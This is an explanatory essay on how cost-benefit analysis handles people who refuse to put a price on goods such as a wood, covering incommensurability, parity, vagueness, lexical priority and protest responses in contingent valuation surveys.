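# Refusals to trade off goods, and how to count them when a policy is chosen by adding up preferences

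## How policies are chosen by adding up preferences

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of choosing between public policies by comparing their gains and losses in money. An analyst lists how a policy would affect people, puts a sum on each effect, subtracts the total losses from the total gains, and compares the result with those of the alternatives, which usually include doing nothing. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. In Britain, the Treasury's manual for officials, *The Green Book* (2026), recommends the method for comparing a shortlist of options in detail.

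Adding up preferences requires a figure, or at least an estimate of one, for everyone the policy affects. Some people refuse to give one, saying that no amount of money would make up for the loss of a forest or a species. Such refusals to state any rate of exchange between goods are awkward for any method that relies on addition. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed for decades about what they mean and how to count them.

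### From preferences to a score

The simplest version adds up well-being. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how well off a person is in a given outcome. This number is usually taken to follow the person's own preferences, so she has more utility in the outcome she prefers.

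*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* (Adler 2013) gives an example with three people. Under the first policy, Jim has a utility of 10, Sue 30 and Laura 40. Under the second, Jim has 11, Sue 25 and Laura 40. The totals are 80 and 76, so a utilitarian picks the first policy, even though Jim, the worst off, would do slightly better under the second.

Adding up preferences only works if a unit of Jim's utility is the same size as a unit of Sue's. A separate condition is that what Sue keeps can make up for what Jim misses. Hansson (2010) points out in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* that a benefit to one person may well be greater than a harm to another and still not cancel it.

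Analysts cannot measure utility directly, so they use money instead. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, set out the standard definitions. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for a change she wants, and willingness to accept is the least she would take as compensation for a change she does not want. In either case, the change and the payment together leave her exactly as well off as before. Which measure applies depends on who has the right to the good. If the residents of a town own a wood, the measure is what they would accept from a builder for it; if the builder owns it, the measure is what they would pay to save it.

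The two figures can differ widely because a person's willingness to pay cannot exceed what she can afford, while her willingness to accept has no upper limit. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains that economic theory predicts a wide gap for public goods with few substitutes that money can buy.

The definition of willingness to accept also assumes that some sum of money would compensate for the loss, which is not obvious even when the stakes are small. In *Comparing Values In Environmental Policies*, the philosopher Maclean (1990) recalls offering his wife $50 to buy her own birthday present, reasoning that he would have spent about $25 and the rest would cover her time. She did not think the money made up for losing the custom.

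Once the analyst has a figure for each person, they add the figures up. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave this sum a justification that avoids comparing one person's well-being with another's. Suppose a footbridge is worth $80 to one neighbour, and a second neighbour would need $50 to put up with it. The first could pay the second $60, which would leave them better off by $20 and $10 respectively. A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still have something left. They do not have to pay the compensation, so the bridge counts as an improvement even if the second neighbour gets no money.

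The compensation test is much less strict than the standard named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which approves a change only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Hansson notes that the Pareto standard has dominated economic theory since the 1930s, yet cost-benefit analysis tends to approve of sacrificing some individuals' interests to collective goals, a tension economists seldom discuss. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the compensation test can also be inconsistent, approving a change and then, once the change has happened, approving its reversal.

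### Money and utility

Cost-benefit analysis and utilitarianism both let one person's gain make up for another's loss, which is the most disputed step in each. Cost-benefit analysis measures those gains and losses in money, while utilitarianism measures them in well-being. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls cost-benefit analysis in its purest form a "consequentialism of money". Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge an act by its outcomes.

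The unit matters because a dollar does not add the same amount to everyone's well-being. In Adler's example, an extra $100,000 makes much less difference to Bill Gates than to someone on an ordinary income, but an unadjusted sum counts both gains as $100,000. Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay, so the preferences of the rich count for more. Adler describes a policy to reduce pollution that richer households would pay a good deal for. Poorer households would bear its cost through higher prices or lower wages, and would on balance rather keep their money. The analysis favours the policy as long as the richer households' gain in dollars exceeds the poorer households' loss. Applied strictly, the textbook method would also put hazardous sites in poor neighbourhoods, because the people there would pay less to avoid a given risk of death. The US government has avoided that result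 by using the same dollar value for everyone's risk, a practice that Adler says has no theoretical basis.

A more principled repair is to weight each person's money by income. In *The Green Book*, the weight is the country's median income divided by the group's median income, all raised to the power 1.3. A gain of $100 therefore counts as about $246 for a member of a group on half the national median, and about $41 for a member of a group on twice the median. The exponent is an estimate of how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer, so the weighted total approximates total utility.

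Governments have not settled on using these weights. British officials who use them must also show the unweighted figures. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget recommended weights with an exponent of 1.4 in November 2023, but in February 2025 it withdrew the whole revised guidance and reinstated the 2003 version (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

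Weights multiply the dollar figure a person names to correct for how much a dollar is worth to that person, so they can't be applied to someone who names no figure.

### Asking people for a figure

An analyst can find market figures for much of what a road does, such as the price of land and the wages of engineers, but a wood that anyone may walk in has no price. People's behaviour sometimes gives a clue to its value. Houses near green space sell for more, and visitors spend time and petrol to reach a beauty spot. But these clues only reflect the value of using a place. Many people care that a wilderness exists even though they never expect to go there. Economists call this passive use value, and it can't be inferred from what people buy.

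Contingent valuation is a survey method that economists developed to find out what people would pay, or accept as compensation, for a change in a good that has no market price. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario in the survey. For example, a council might be thinking of buying a wood to save it from felling. An interviewer describes the wood, what would happen to it otherwise, how the purchase would work and how residents would pay for it. The interviewer then asks residents whether they would vote for or against the purchase if it added a one-time charge of $60 to their household's taxes.

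Other households hear different amounts. The analyst uses the share who vote yes at each amount to estimate how willingness to pay varies across the population, then multiplies the average by the number of households. A follow-up question narrows the range for each household. Someone who voted yes at $60 might hear $120 next, and someone who voted no might hear $30. A household that votes yes at $60 and no at $120 is willing to pay somewhere between those amounts.

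The best-known survey of this type followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues developed the survey over 18 months, using focus groups and four pilot surveys, as they describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview explaining the damage, a programme to prevent another such spill, and how people would pay for it. They then asked respondents whether they would vote for the programme if it meant paying a stated one-off tax.

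The team chose a yes-or-no vote because, if the government can compel payment, a respondent does best by answering truthfully. When two designs seemed equally good, the team chose the one likely to give the lower total, so it counted "don't know" as a vote against. The estimate still came to about $3 billion for the American public. Carson compares this with another team's figure of $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound, which shows how much of the total came from people who would never see it.

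Exxon sponsored research that concluded the method was unreliable. A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow was cautiously favourable, provided surveys met strict guidelines. *The Green Book* is less favourable, and allows such surveys only where good evidence from behaviour is lacking.

Because the public had suffered a loss, the Alaska survey should in theory have asked what people would accept for it. The researchers asked about willingness to pay instead, partly because respondents find that question more believable. A person who thinks Prince William Sound is beyond price can easily answer it without revealing that she refuses to trade the Sound away. She votes yes at any cost she can afford and is recorded as willing to pay at least that much. If she were asked what she would accept to let the Sound go, her refusal would show. Beckerman and Pasek (1997),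 in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, report that people often react to such questions as if to an improper proposal, and either give no figure or give an infinite one.

### Two assumptions about preferences

Hansson thinks that part of this hostility comes from mistaking the analyst's figures for prices. The sum put on a human life is what society pays, or ought to pay, to save one, not an amount for which anyone may buy one. But he adds that the problem would remain even if the analysis didn't use money, because somebody would still have to decide how many cases of juvenile diabetes are as bad as one death, or how much human suffering is as bad as the extinction of an antelope species.

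The problem with adding up preferences starts with an assumption about the people who hold them. Beckerman and Pasek explain that standard economics supposes a utility function can represent everything a person cares about using one kind of unit. This depends largely on her preferences meeting two conditions.

Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. If a resident's preferences are complete, she can compare keeping the wood with losing it and receiving $1,000, $10,000 or $1 million. Her willingness to accept is the sum at which she switches from keeping the wood to taking the money. If she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good, there is no such sum.

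Continuity is the assumption that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be outweighed. Suppose the resident has the wood, and someone offers her $100 to accept some risk of losing the wood. She refuses when the risk is one in two. Continuity requires that she would accept at some risk above zero, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion. Economists use gambles like this one to measure utility. The highest risk she will accept shows how bad the loss is for her compared with how good the $100 is. If she refuses at every risk, however small, no finite number is large enough to represent the loss.

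"No sum would do" seems to violate either completeness or continuity. If the resident means that she cannot rank the wood against money, her preferences are incomplete. If she means that she ranks the wood above any amount of money, her preferences are complete but may violate continuity. They need not, because a person can refuse every sum for the certain loss of the wood and still accept a one-in-a-billion risk of losing it for $100. In that case, the loss has a finite utility, but no amount of money is enough to offset it.

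### A road through a wood

For example, a town of 100 people might have to decide whether to build a road that would destroy an old wood. Incomes in the town are similar, so a dollar means about the same to everyone and no one's dollars need extra weight. The road is worth $100 to each of seventy residents. Another twenty would each need $150 to accept the loss of the wood. The remaining ten say no amount would be enough.

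The council plans to add up its residents' figures and build if the total is positive. Ninety residents have given figures it can use. For the other ten, it could follow one of several existing practices. Survey analysts often label such answers protest responses because they take the respondents to be rejecting the question rather than reporting a value. The British Treasury asks officials who cannot price an effect to count it in some other way, such as by the number of species harmed, or to describe it in words if they cannot count it. Carson observes that a good without a figure tends to be given one implicitly. Its implied value is unlimited if a regulation bans the activity outright, and zero if the analysis leaves the good out.

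The council's sheet has a hundred lines. Seventy read plus $100 and twenty read minus $150. What should it write on the other ten?

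## Five things a refusal to trade can express

The council can't decide what to write until it knows what the ten residents mean by "no amount would be enough", which could be any of five things. A resident might know that she prefers the wood to the road but have no unit for measuring how much more she prefers it. She might be unable to rank the wood against money at all. It might be vague, even to her, which of the two is better. She might rank the wood above every sum of money. Or she might think that anyone who puts a price on the wood has already stopped valuing it properly.

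Philosophers have called nearly all of these "incommensurability". The idea comes from Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts six ideas that writers on value have used the word for, and recommends keeping it for the lack of a common unit.

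### No common unit

Two goods are incommensurable when no single scale of units measures both precisely. They are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them, so that nobody can even rank them. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", specifies how two things compare, whereas "not better than" only excludes a possibility.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang points out that goods can be incommensurable without being incomparable. One act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. She adds that every comparison must be made in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, but not for writing on a blackboard. Likewise, the question "Is the wood better than the road?" is incomplete until the council says whether it means better for the resident or for the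 town.

Environmental disputes often involve goods that people can rank but not measure in one unit. Trainor (2006), in *Realms of Value*, studied the conflict over a national monument that President Clinton created in southern Utah in 1996, which blocked the mining of about 11 billion tons of coal. A canyon in such a place might contain coal, rare fossils and a site sacred to American Indians. A painter can express the canyon's beauty, but the painting's price measures what buyers will pay for it, not how beautiful the canyon is. Officials nonetheless regularly rank plans for such land.

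The lack of a unit need not stop the council from including a resident's preference in its sum. If she can rank the wood against various payments, she can still have an amount at which she would switch to the money, even if she insists that it doesn't measure what the wood is worth. But she can fairly object if the council treats the size of the total as meaningful. Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, argues that the size of the total means nothing if people's figures reflect only the order of their preferences. An analyst who recommends a project with a net benefit of £10 million over one with £5 million is assuming that the figures also measure how much people gain.

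### The small-improvement test

Some residents can't produce even a ranking. One might suspect that they are simply indifferent, finding the wood and some sum of money equally good. Philosophers have a way to check, called the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz's example, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist. In Chang's version, it goes like this:

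1. The person judges that neither career is better than the other.
2. Someone adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary, which makes that career slightly better than it was.
3. The person judges that the improved career as a clarinettist is still not better than the career as a lawyer.

The third judgement rules out the two careers being equal, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. In symbols, A+ > A and A = B together imply A+ > B, but the person denies that A+ is better than B. So by her judgements, neither A nor B is better, and they aren't equal either.

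Aldred applies the test to a case similar to the council's, adapted from the philosopher James Griffin. A proposed road would destroy a beautiful copse. A resident is better off with the copse than with the road alone, but some very large payment would more than make up for losing it. For a wide range of payments in between, she can't say either option is better. Suppose $20,000 falls within this range. The road plus $20,500 is clearly better for her than the road plus $20,000, but she still can't say whether it is better or worse than the copse. If the copse and the road plus $20,000 were exactly equal, the extra $500 would make the road the better option.

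Aldred calls this relation rough equality and leaves its exact nature open. A resident in this position has no willingness to accept in the textbook sense, because no sum leaves her exactly as well off as before. If she truthfully said that no amount is the right amount, a surveyor could easily record this as "no amount is enough", even though she might take $1 million without hesitation.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

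The test shows that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Raz concluded that they are incomparable. That follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, which Chang disputes. She thinks the careers may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though none of those three relations holds. She explains this by likening differences in value to distances. London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart by air, a distance that is greater than zero but doesn't favour either city, and parity would be a difference in value of that kind.

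The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Chang's main argument that such pairs are comparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal either. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements could make the sculptor as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

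The weak point is the claim about tiny improvements. One hair never seems to make the difference between being bald and not bald, but it doesn't follow that a man with ten thousand hairs is bald. The philosopher John Broome thinks hard comparisons are like baldness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle whether they are bald. If "better" is vague in the same way, it is neither true nor false that the lawyer's career is better. Raz and Chang both hold that it is false.

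Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, explains how the vagueness could come from the exchange rate between two goods. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between a trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Which is better for her overall depends on how much money a given amount of excitement is worth, and that exchange rate is vague. If the price of the Churchill trip rises by five kronor (about 50 euro cents), the trip becomes slightly worse, but it is still unclear which holiday is better for her.

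Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on a general principle, which can be illustrated with two philosophers, Alf and Beth. If it is false that Beth is the better philosopher, and not false that Alf is, then it is true that Alf is. Erik Carlson found a counterexample. Suppose Alf and Beth are equal in everything that certainly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether that matters. Beth is definitely not better, yet it seems unclear whether Alf is.

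Elson finds such counterexamples decisive but defends the vagueness view on other grounds. He argues that words like "better" are vague anyway, so vagueness can explain the hard cases without any new relation. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness excludes incommensurability and describes a model that allows both.

The small-improvement test can't settle this dispute, because the person choosing a career would give the same three answers whoever was right. She would also give them if one career were better and she didn't know which. The legal scholar Donald Regan believes that for any two things, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that in hard cases people don't know which. Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, taken advice and argued at length, and still judges that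 neither is more talented. It is hard to see what the committee is missing. Her reply is weaker for a resident who has had thirty seconds to think about a survey question.

Incomparability, parity and vagueness leave the council with much the same gap in its data. Over some range of payments, the resident doesn't clearly prefer either the wood or the money, and isn't clearly indifferent between them. Whether the council may treat her as indifferent anyway is a separate question. The three views differ, though, on whether a choice between the options can be justified. Chang thinks a choice can be justified if the options are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

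A person can also have a definite preference between things that are on a par. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* summarises a proposal by Rabinowicz that two things are on a par if a person may rationally prefer either one. Two neighbours could then have opposite preferences about the wood without either making a mistake, and neither would have a gap in her ranking.

### "Never" and "I cannot compare them"

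A resident who gives the wood lexical priority also has a complete ranking. She ranks options by the wood first and uses money only to break ties, so no amount of money makes up for any loss of the wood. The name comes from the lexicon, or dictionary, where every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, whatever letters follow.

Under lexical priority, her preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. She prefers the option with more of the wood. If both contain the same amount of the wood, she prefers the one with more money. If they also contain the same amount of money, she is indifferent.

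Suppose the council offers two residents $1,000 each to accept the road, then $1 million, then $1 billion. One says "never" because she prefers the wood every time. The other says "I cannot compare them". She doesn't prefer either the wood or the money, and she isn't indifferent between them. Neither resident has a willingness to accept, so they look the same on the council's sheet. But if the council leaves both out, it ignores a stated preference only in the first resident's case.

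Chang also describes a "never" that is less strict than lexical priority because it has a threshold. Under lexical priority, no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use of even a little finger. With a threshold, enough chocolate might make up for the little finger, but no amount would make up for a big toe. Similarly, a resident might sell a few trees but refuse any price for the whole wood.

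She might also refuse every sum because there is a limit to what money can do for her. Aldred illustrates this with a formula for a person's well-being, v, given her income, Y:

v = a − b/(c + Y)

Here a, b and c are positive constants. More money always makes her better off, but v never reaches a. Suppose a is 10, b is 90 and c is 10, with income in thousands of dollars. Her well-being is then 7 on $20,000 a year, 9 on $80,000 and 9.9 on $890,000. If her income is now $20,000, no increase could raise her well-being by as much as 3. If losing the wood would lower it by 4, no sum of money can compensate her.

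But the loss is still only 4, so Aldred distinguishes an infinite valuation from an infinite loss. The gains to other people could easily exceed that. Broome makes a similar point about an analyst who measures costs in roses. No quantity of roses could compensate a person for a major loss, so the analyst would find that many projects had an infinite cost, even though some were improvements.

Something other than money might also make up for the loss. Aldred's example is a new local hospital, which a person can't normally buy for herself however much money she has. He admits that a copse is unlikely to be worth so much to anyone, and thinks rough equality is the more plausible explanation in that case.

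### When naming a price is the offence

Some people object to the offer itself. Raz argued that refusing to compare certain goods with money is part of having those goods, an idea known as constitutive incommensurability. In one of his examples, someone offers a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept.

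In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) reconstructs Raz's argument using the example of an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. In Raz's view, a friend must refuse the money and resent the offer, because these reactions express her respect for the friendship. He argues that she therefore can't believe the friendship is worth less than the money, or the same. He argues that she also can't believe it is worth more, because then she should be happy to buy a friend at the right price, and she would refuse to do that too. The remaining possibility is that she believes the two are incomparable.

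Raz concluded that nobody can be a friend without believing this. He thought that people who say money matters more to them than friends are incapable of having friends, though they aren't mistaken.

Raz's account also explains why many people who would turn the billionaire down would still move away from their friends for a better-paid job. He holds that exchanging a friend directly for cash symbolises a lack of respect that moving away does not. Similarly, a resident might reject any payment for the wood as an insult and still take a job in a city with no woods nearby.

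Chang objects that a belief in incomparability can't express respect for friendship, because incomparability is symmetric. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is incomparable with friendship. Similarly, someone who finds the lawyer's career incomparable with the clarinettist's isn't expressing respect for the lawyer's career.

She also shows that an ordinary ranking could produce the same behaviour. A person might think it best to avoid any exchange of friends for money, second best to have the friend and third best to have the money. This person would then refuse to trade in either direction. Raz concedes that such a ranking fits people's choices, but denies that it reflects how they value friendship.

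Chang herself suggests that the friendship with Eve is "emphatically better" than the money. It is better than a million dollars, and stays better however many dollars the billionaire adds. This isn't true of every friendship. She thinks a million dollars would be better than a slightly strained friendship with the local butcher.

If Chang is right, an indignant resident may really mean "never". Her indignation alone doesn't show that she does, because people can resent being asked for a price whether or not they could rank the options.

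### What the arguments for incomparability prove

Chang thinks many other arguments for incomparability prove less than their supporters claim. In her 1997 chapter, she examines seven types and finds none convincing.

A refusal to trade most often expresses the view that some things are too different to compare. Chang answers this view with an imaginary painter, Talentlessi. Mozart and Michelangelo worked in very different arts, but so did Mozart and Talentlessi, and Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi. So a difference in kind isn't enough to make things incomparable. Likewise, the wood is very different from a parking space, but most people could say which they would rather keep.

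Another argument is that things are incomparable when each is better in some way. Chang's counterexample is a commuter who wants the more relaxing journey. The train spares her the traffic, but its tracks are so rickety that she never knows when it will arrive. The car is clearly more relaxing overall, even though the train is better in one respect. A third argument is that people can't settle some choices by adding and subtracting amounts of value. Chang replies that comparing two things doesn't require a calculation. And even if nobody can find out which of two things is better, one of them may still be better.

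Aldred is sympathetic to these criticisms, but he thinks they do little to defend cost-benefit analysis. The analyst needs one sum of money that exactly matches the loss. If the copse is roughly equal to, or on a par with, a wide range of payments, then it is comparable with money, but no single sum matches it exactly.

Chang's criticisms are also about which things are better, not about the preferences the council is collecting. The small-improvement argument applies to preferences too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that version to the 1950s, before Raz's book. So a resident can fail the test for exact indifference even if woods and money are comparable in value.

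### Questioning the ten residents

The council could send someone back to ask the ten residents what they meant. For each meaning, the table gives something a resident might say, a follow-up question and the answer that would show this is what she meant.

| What she means | What she might say | Follow-up question | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no common unit | "I'd rather have the wood, but I can't tell you by how much." | "Would you choose the wood or the road plus $1,000? What about the road plus $50,000?" | She chooses each time, and at some sum she switches to the road. |
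| The options are incomparable or on a par | "I can't say which I'd rather have." | "You couldn't choose between the wood and the road plus $20,000. What if we made it $20,500?" | "I still can't say." |
| It is vague which is better | "It depends what you mean by better." | "If we fixed exactly how much walks, birdsong and journey times count, would you know?" | "Yes, then I would." |
| The wood has lexical priority | "I'd keep the wood whatever you offered." | "What about $1 billion? And would you sell us just one tree?" | "No, and no." |
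| Pricing the wood is incompatible with valuing it | "I won't put a price on it." | "Would you take a better-paid job in a town with no wood?" | "I might, but I still won't discuss a payment." |

The offer of an extra $500 shows whether a resident was merely indifferent, but it can't separate vagueness from incomparability or parity, because she would hesitate in all three cases. Asking her to imagine fixed weights is less reliable, because a resident who thinks the options are incomparable might also give an answer once she has the weights, while insisting that they are arbitrary.

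Understanding a "never" may take several more questions. If the resident would sell one tree but not the whole wood, her priority has a threshold. If she would give up the wood for a hospital, or accept a one-in-a-billion risk of losing it for $100, the wood doesn't have strict priority over everything else. In each case, she still definitely prefers keeping the wood to any payment.

Suppose there turn out to be two residents of each type. The council now has new figures to enter for only two of the ten, the ones who had only lacked a unit, and those two may object to having their figures added up. The two who say "never" prefer the wood at any price. Four have no clear preference over some range of payments, though they may well prefer the wood to a road with no payment. The last two still won't discuss money, and the council doesn't know whether they have a ranking.

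## What people who refuse to name a price say they mean

When researchers ask people why they won't put a price on something, many talk about matters other than the thing itself, such as whether they trust politicians or who should pay. Some of these answers don't fit any of the five meanings. The council's follow-up questions, however, are based on the assumption that all ten residents were saying something about the wood.

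### The view of Rangitoto

Rangitoto is a forested volcanic island off Auckland, New Zealand. In *What is the Value of Rangitoto Island?*, Vadnjal and O'Connor (1994) describe a survey of people in St Heliers Bay, a suburb with a clear view of the island. They showed 240 respondents two photographs, one of the island as it was and one to which an artist had added buildings along the shore and up the lower slopes. The great majority preferred the island without buildings.

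Each respondent then answered one of two questionnaires. The first asked them to assume that the development already had approval, and the second asked them to assume that the island was already protected. Both asked for the largest one-off contribution they would make to a private trust fund to keep the island undeveloped.

After a fairly ordinary contingent valuation survey, the researchers asked respondents whether the sum was an accurate measure of what protecting the view was worth to them, and asked anyone who said no to explain why. Some were unused to paying for a view or wanted a figure to start from, problems a better questionnaire might have fixed. Another 151 people, or 63% of the sample, gave explanations that didn't fit the usual reading of a payment as a measure of value.

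Most people were willing to give something, but many thought of the money as a donation, a token of commitment or a contribution to a fighting fund to stop the developers. They also talked about petitions and giving up their time. How much they would give depended on how much the campaign needed, whether it had any chance of winning and how many other people were contributing. One person would have given everything they had if nobody else could save the island.

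These are sensible things to consider before donating to a campaign, but they don't affect how much better off a person would be if the island stayed green. An analyst who saw only the sums would have mistaken them for valuations.

The researchers also asked what it would take to make respondents happy about the development if it went ahead. Almost all concluded that nothing could compensate them. Some said the island, unlike a car or a house, wasn't the kind of thing that could be bought and sold. Some felt that taking money would mean approving of the buildings. Others would have accepted the money but wouldn't have seen it as making up for the loss.

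This is weaker evidence of infinite values than it looks. The question set a higher standard than willingness to accept does, because a payment could leave someone as well off as before without making her happy about the development. The survey also asked for voluntary contributions to a trust, which encouraged people to think of their payments as donations. Survey-design guidance published in 2017 advises against voluntary payments because people can leave the giving to others. The remarks come from a few interviews that Vadnjal and O'Connor chose for their variety, so it isn't clear how common each view was.

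A compulsory tax might have ended the talk of donations, but it wouldn't have satisfied people who said they shouldn't have to pay for something they already owned. In economists' terms, they objected that the survey asked about willingness to pay instead of willingness to accept. Someone who resents paying to keep her own property may still be willing to sell it. Other respondents said nobody owned Rangitoto. On that view, nobody is entitled to sell it either, so asking what people would accept is no better than asking what they would pay.

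### Sorting protests from zeros

In most surveys, analysts look for protests only among people who offer nothing. They ask these people why in a follow-up question and sort the reasons into two groups. People who can't afford to pay, or don't care about the good, have a true willingness to pay of zero. People who say that the government should pay, or that nobody should put a price on such things, are protesting, and analysts assume that they may value the good even though they offered nothing.

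In the survey in *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents didn't want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. Of those 353, 37% said they couldn't afford to and 32% said they already gave to another cause. The researchers counted both reasons as true zeros. Another 11% said they wouldn't donate to any fund of this kind, which the researchers counted as a protest. The boundary between true zeros and protests is debatable, because someone who already gives to a cancer charity might care a good deal about birds and feel that she has done her share.

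In a survey covering several European countries, reported in *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, 14.8% of respondents offered nothing. More than half of them said such a system was the government's task. They may well have wanted the government to build it and been content for their taxes to pay for it.

Analysts can do three things with a protest once they have found it:

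- They can drop the respondent from the sample. If they then multiply the average by the whole population, they are in effect assuming that protesters have the same average value as everyone else.
- They can record a zero, which assumes that she would gain nothing.
- They can impute a figure, which means estimating what she would have said from the answers of similar people who did name a sum.

Dropping protesters is the most common of the three, and the researchers in the disease survey did this. Their protesters were poorer, older and less educated than the other respondents, so leaving them out also changed whose preferences the estimate represented.

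How analysts treat protest responses can change a policy's total, but they haven't agreed on the best method. According to the 2017 guidance, deciding who is a protester often depends on the analyst's judgement. It recommends that researchers explain how they decided and, if protests are common enough to matter, test how much the results depend on that decision. Some researchers instead try to prevent protests by testing the questionnaire in advance or urging respondents to go along with the scenario.

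### How common protests are

*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) combined 254 samples from 157 studies. On average, just under 18% of respondents protested, but the share ranged from 0% to 59%.

More recent surveys have found protest rates both above and below that average. *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems* describes a US survey that asked people whether they would pay between $20 and $100 a year for a state-wide programme. Of general residents, 16.4% voted no in protest and 8% voted no for other reasons. Only 4.3% of lake association members protested. In Japan, *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* found above-average protest rates, which rose in 2015. The rise may not be real, because wider internet access had changed who answered the survey.

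These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a protest. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for meat and eggs from better-treated animals. The examples included eggs from farms that raised male chicks instead of killing them, and pork from pigs with an extra square metre of space. They collected reasons both from people who offered money and from people who didn't.

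The share of protesters in the sample is 8.7% if a protester must both give a protest reason and offer nothing for at least one of the improvements, and 32.3% if the reason alone is enough. Only about a quarter of the larger group had offered zero for any improvement. On average, the larger group would have paid an extra €2.67 for a kilo of pork from pigs with more space, not far below the €3.01 everyone else would have paid. A survey that asked for reasons only from people who offered zero would have counted most of these protesters as ordinary buyers.

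Frey and Pirscher conclude that many protesters have moral reasons and that few are confused or irrational. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that a third of the sample thought animal welfare was beyond price. Only 15.5% of the reasons given in the larger group were that animal welfare is a moral issue that money can't regulate. Another 14.7% were that the question was too difficult or that the respondent needed more information, 14.3% were that the government should deal with the problem, and 6.1% were that people can expect animals to be treated well without paying extra.

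Many respondents also wrote that they didn't want to pay for one improvement at a time. They would have paid around €10 for a guarantee that the animals were well treated in every respect, but the survey didn't offer one.

The sample probably missed some of the firmest refusers. It came mostly from a university mailing list, and the researchers excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans because they wouldn't buy the meat or eggs anyway. People who have given up meat on principle seem more likely than most to reject the idea of paying for kinder farming.

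When researchers pooled 38 surveys with almost 53,000 responses, they found more protests when people had to think of a sum themselves and fewer in choice experiments, where respondents choose between packages that each have a price. Among the choice experiments, the odds of a protest were more than five times as high for goods that aren't sold in markets as for goods that are. People who used the good were less likely to protest, which fits the low figure for lake association members.

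A low rate of protest doesn't prove that people accept the question, though, because some surveys give them little opportunity to reject it. Macknight and Medvecky (2021), in *‘It’s not like any survey I’ve ever seen before’*, invited residents of New Zealand's Otago Peninsula to help design a choice experiment about managing its wildlife. The residents picked the method, discussed what it should cover and tested a draft. In such a survey, people might choose between paying NZ$50 a year for a large marine park and NZ$20 for a small one. Macknight and Medvecky argue that this format is based on the assumption that people must make trade-offs. A resident who rejects such trade-offs can still pick the large park every time, and her refusal then goes unnoticed, as it could in the Alaska survey.

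Refusals can also be recorded as no votes. Some surveys let people decline to vote. Studies have found that without this option, the people who would have used it tend to vote no. The analyst then can't tell them apart from people who think the good isn't worth the money.

### Who puts nature first

Economists who found many refusals in the 1980s and 1990s often suspected lexical priority. Vadnjal and O'Connor cite two cases. In 1980, Robert Rowe and colleagues found that slightly more than half of their respondents either wanted infinite compensation for hazier air or wouldn't cooperate. In 1991, Thomas Stevens and colleagues found that 62% of theirs would pay nothing to restore wildlife.

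Lexical priority would predict the first result, at least for the people who asked for infinite compensation. The second is puzzling, because someone who ranks wildlife above any amount of money should be willing to pay a great deal for it. A zero can't be a sign of lexical priority unless she also objects to paying. Several researchers, including Stevens, Clive Spash and Nick Hanley, thought that many refusers did object, because these people believed that animals, plants and ecosystems had absolute rights. If wildlife has a right to protection whatever the cost to society, that protection shouldn't depend on what anyone will pay.

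Researchers in Finland tested whether the rights of nature were the only source of such refusals. The European Union was setting up Natura 2000, a network of protected areas, and many Finns thought the plan violated the rights of private landowners. In November 1997, the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 2,400 randomly chosen people, and 1,085 replied. It asked whether they would choose to extend Finland's protected areas if doing so raised their household's income tax by a stated amount, which ranged from 60 to 1,200 marks (about $10 to $200).

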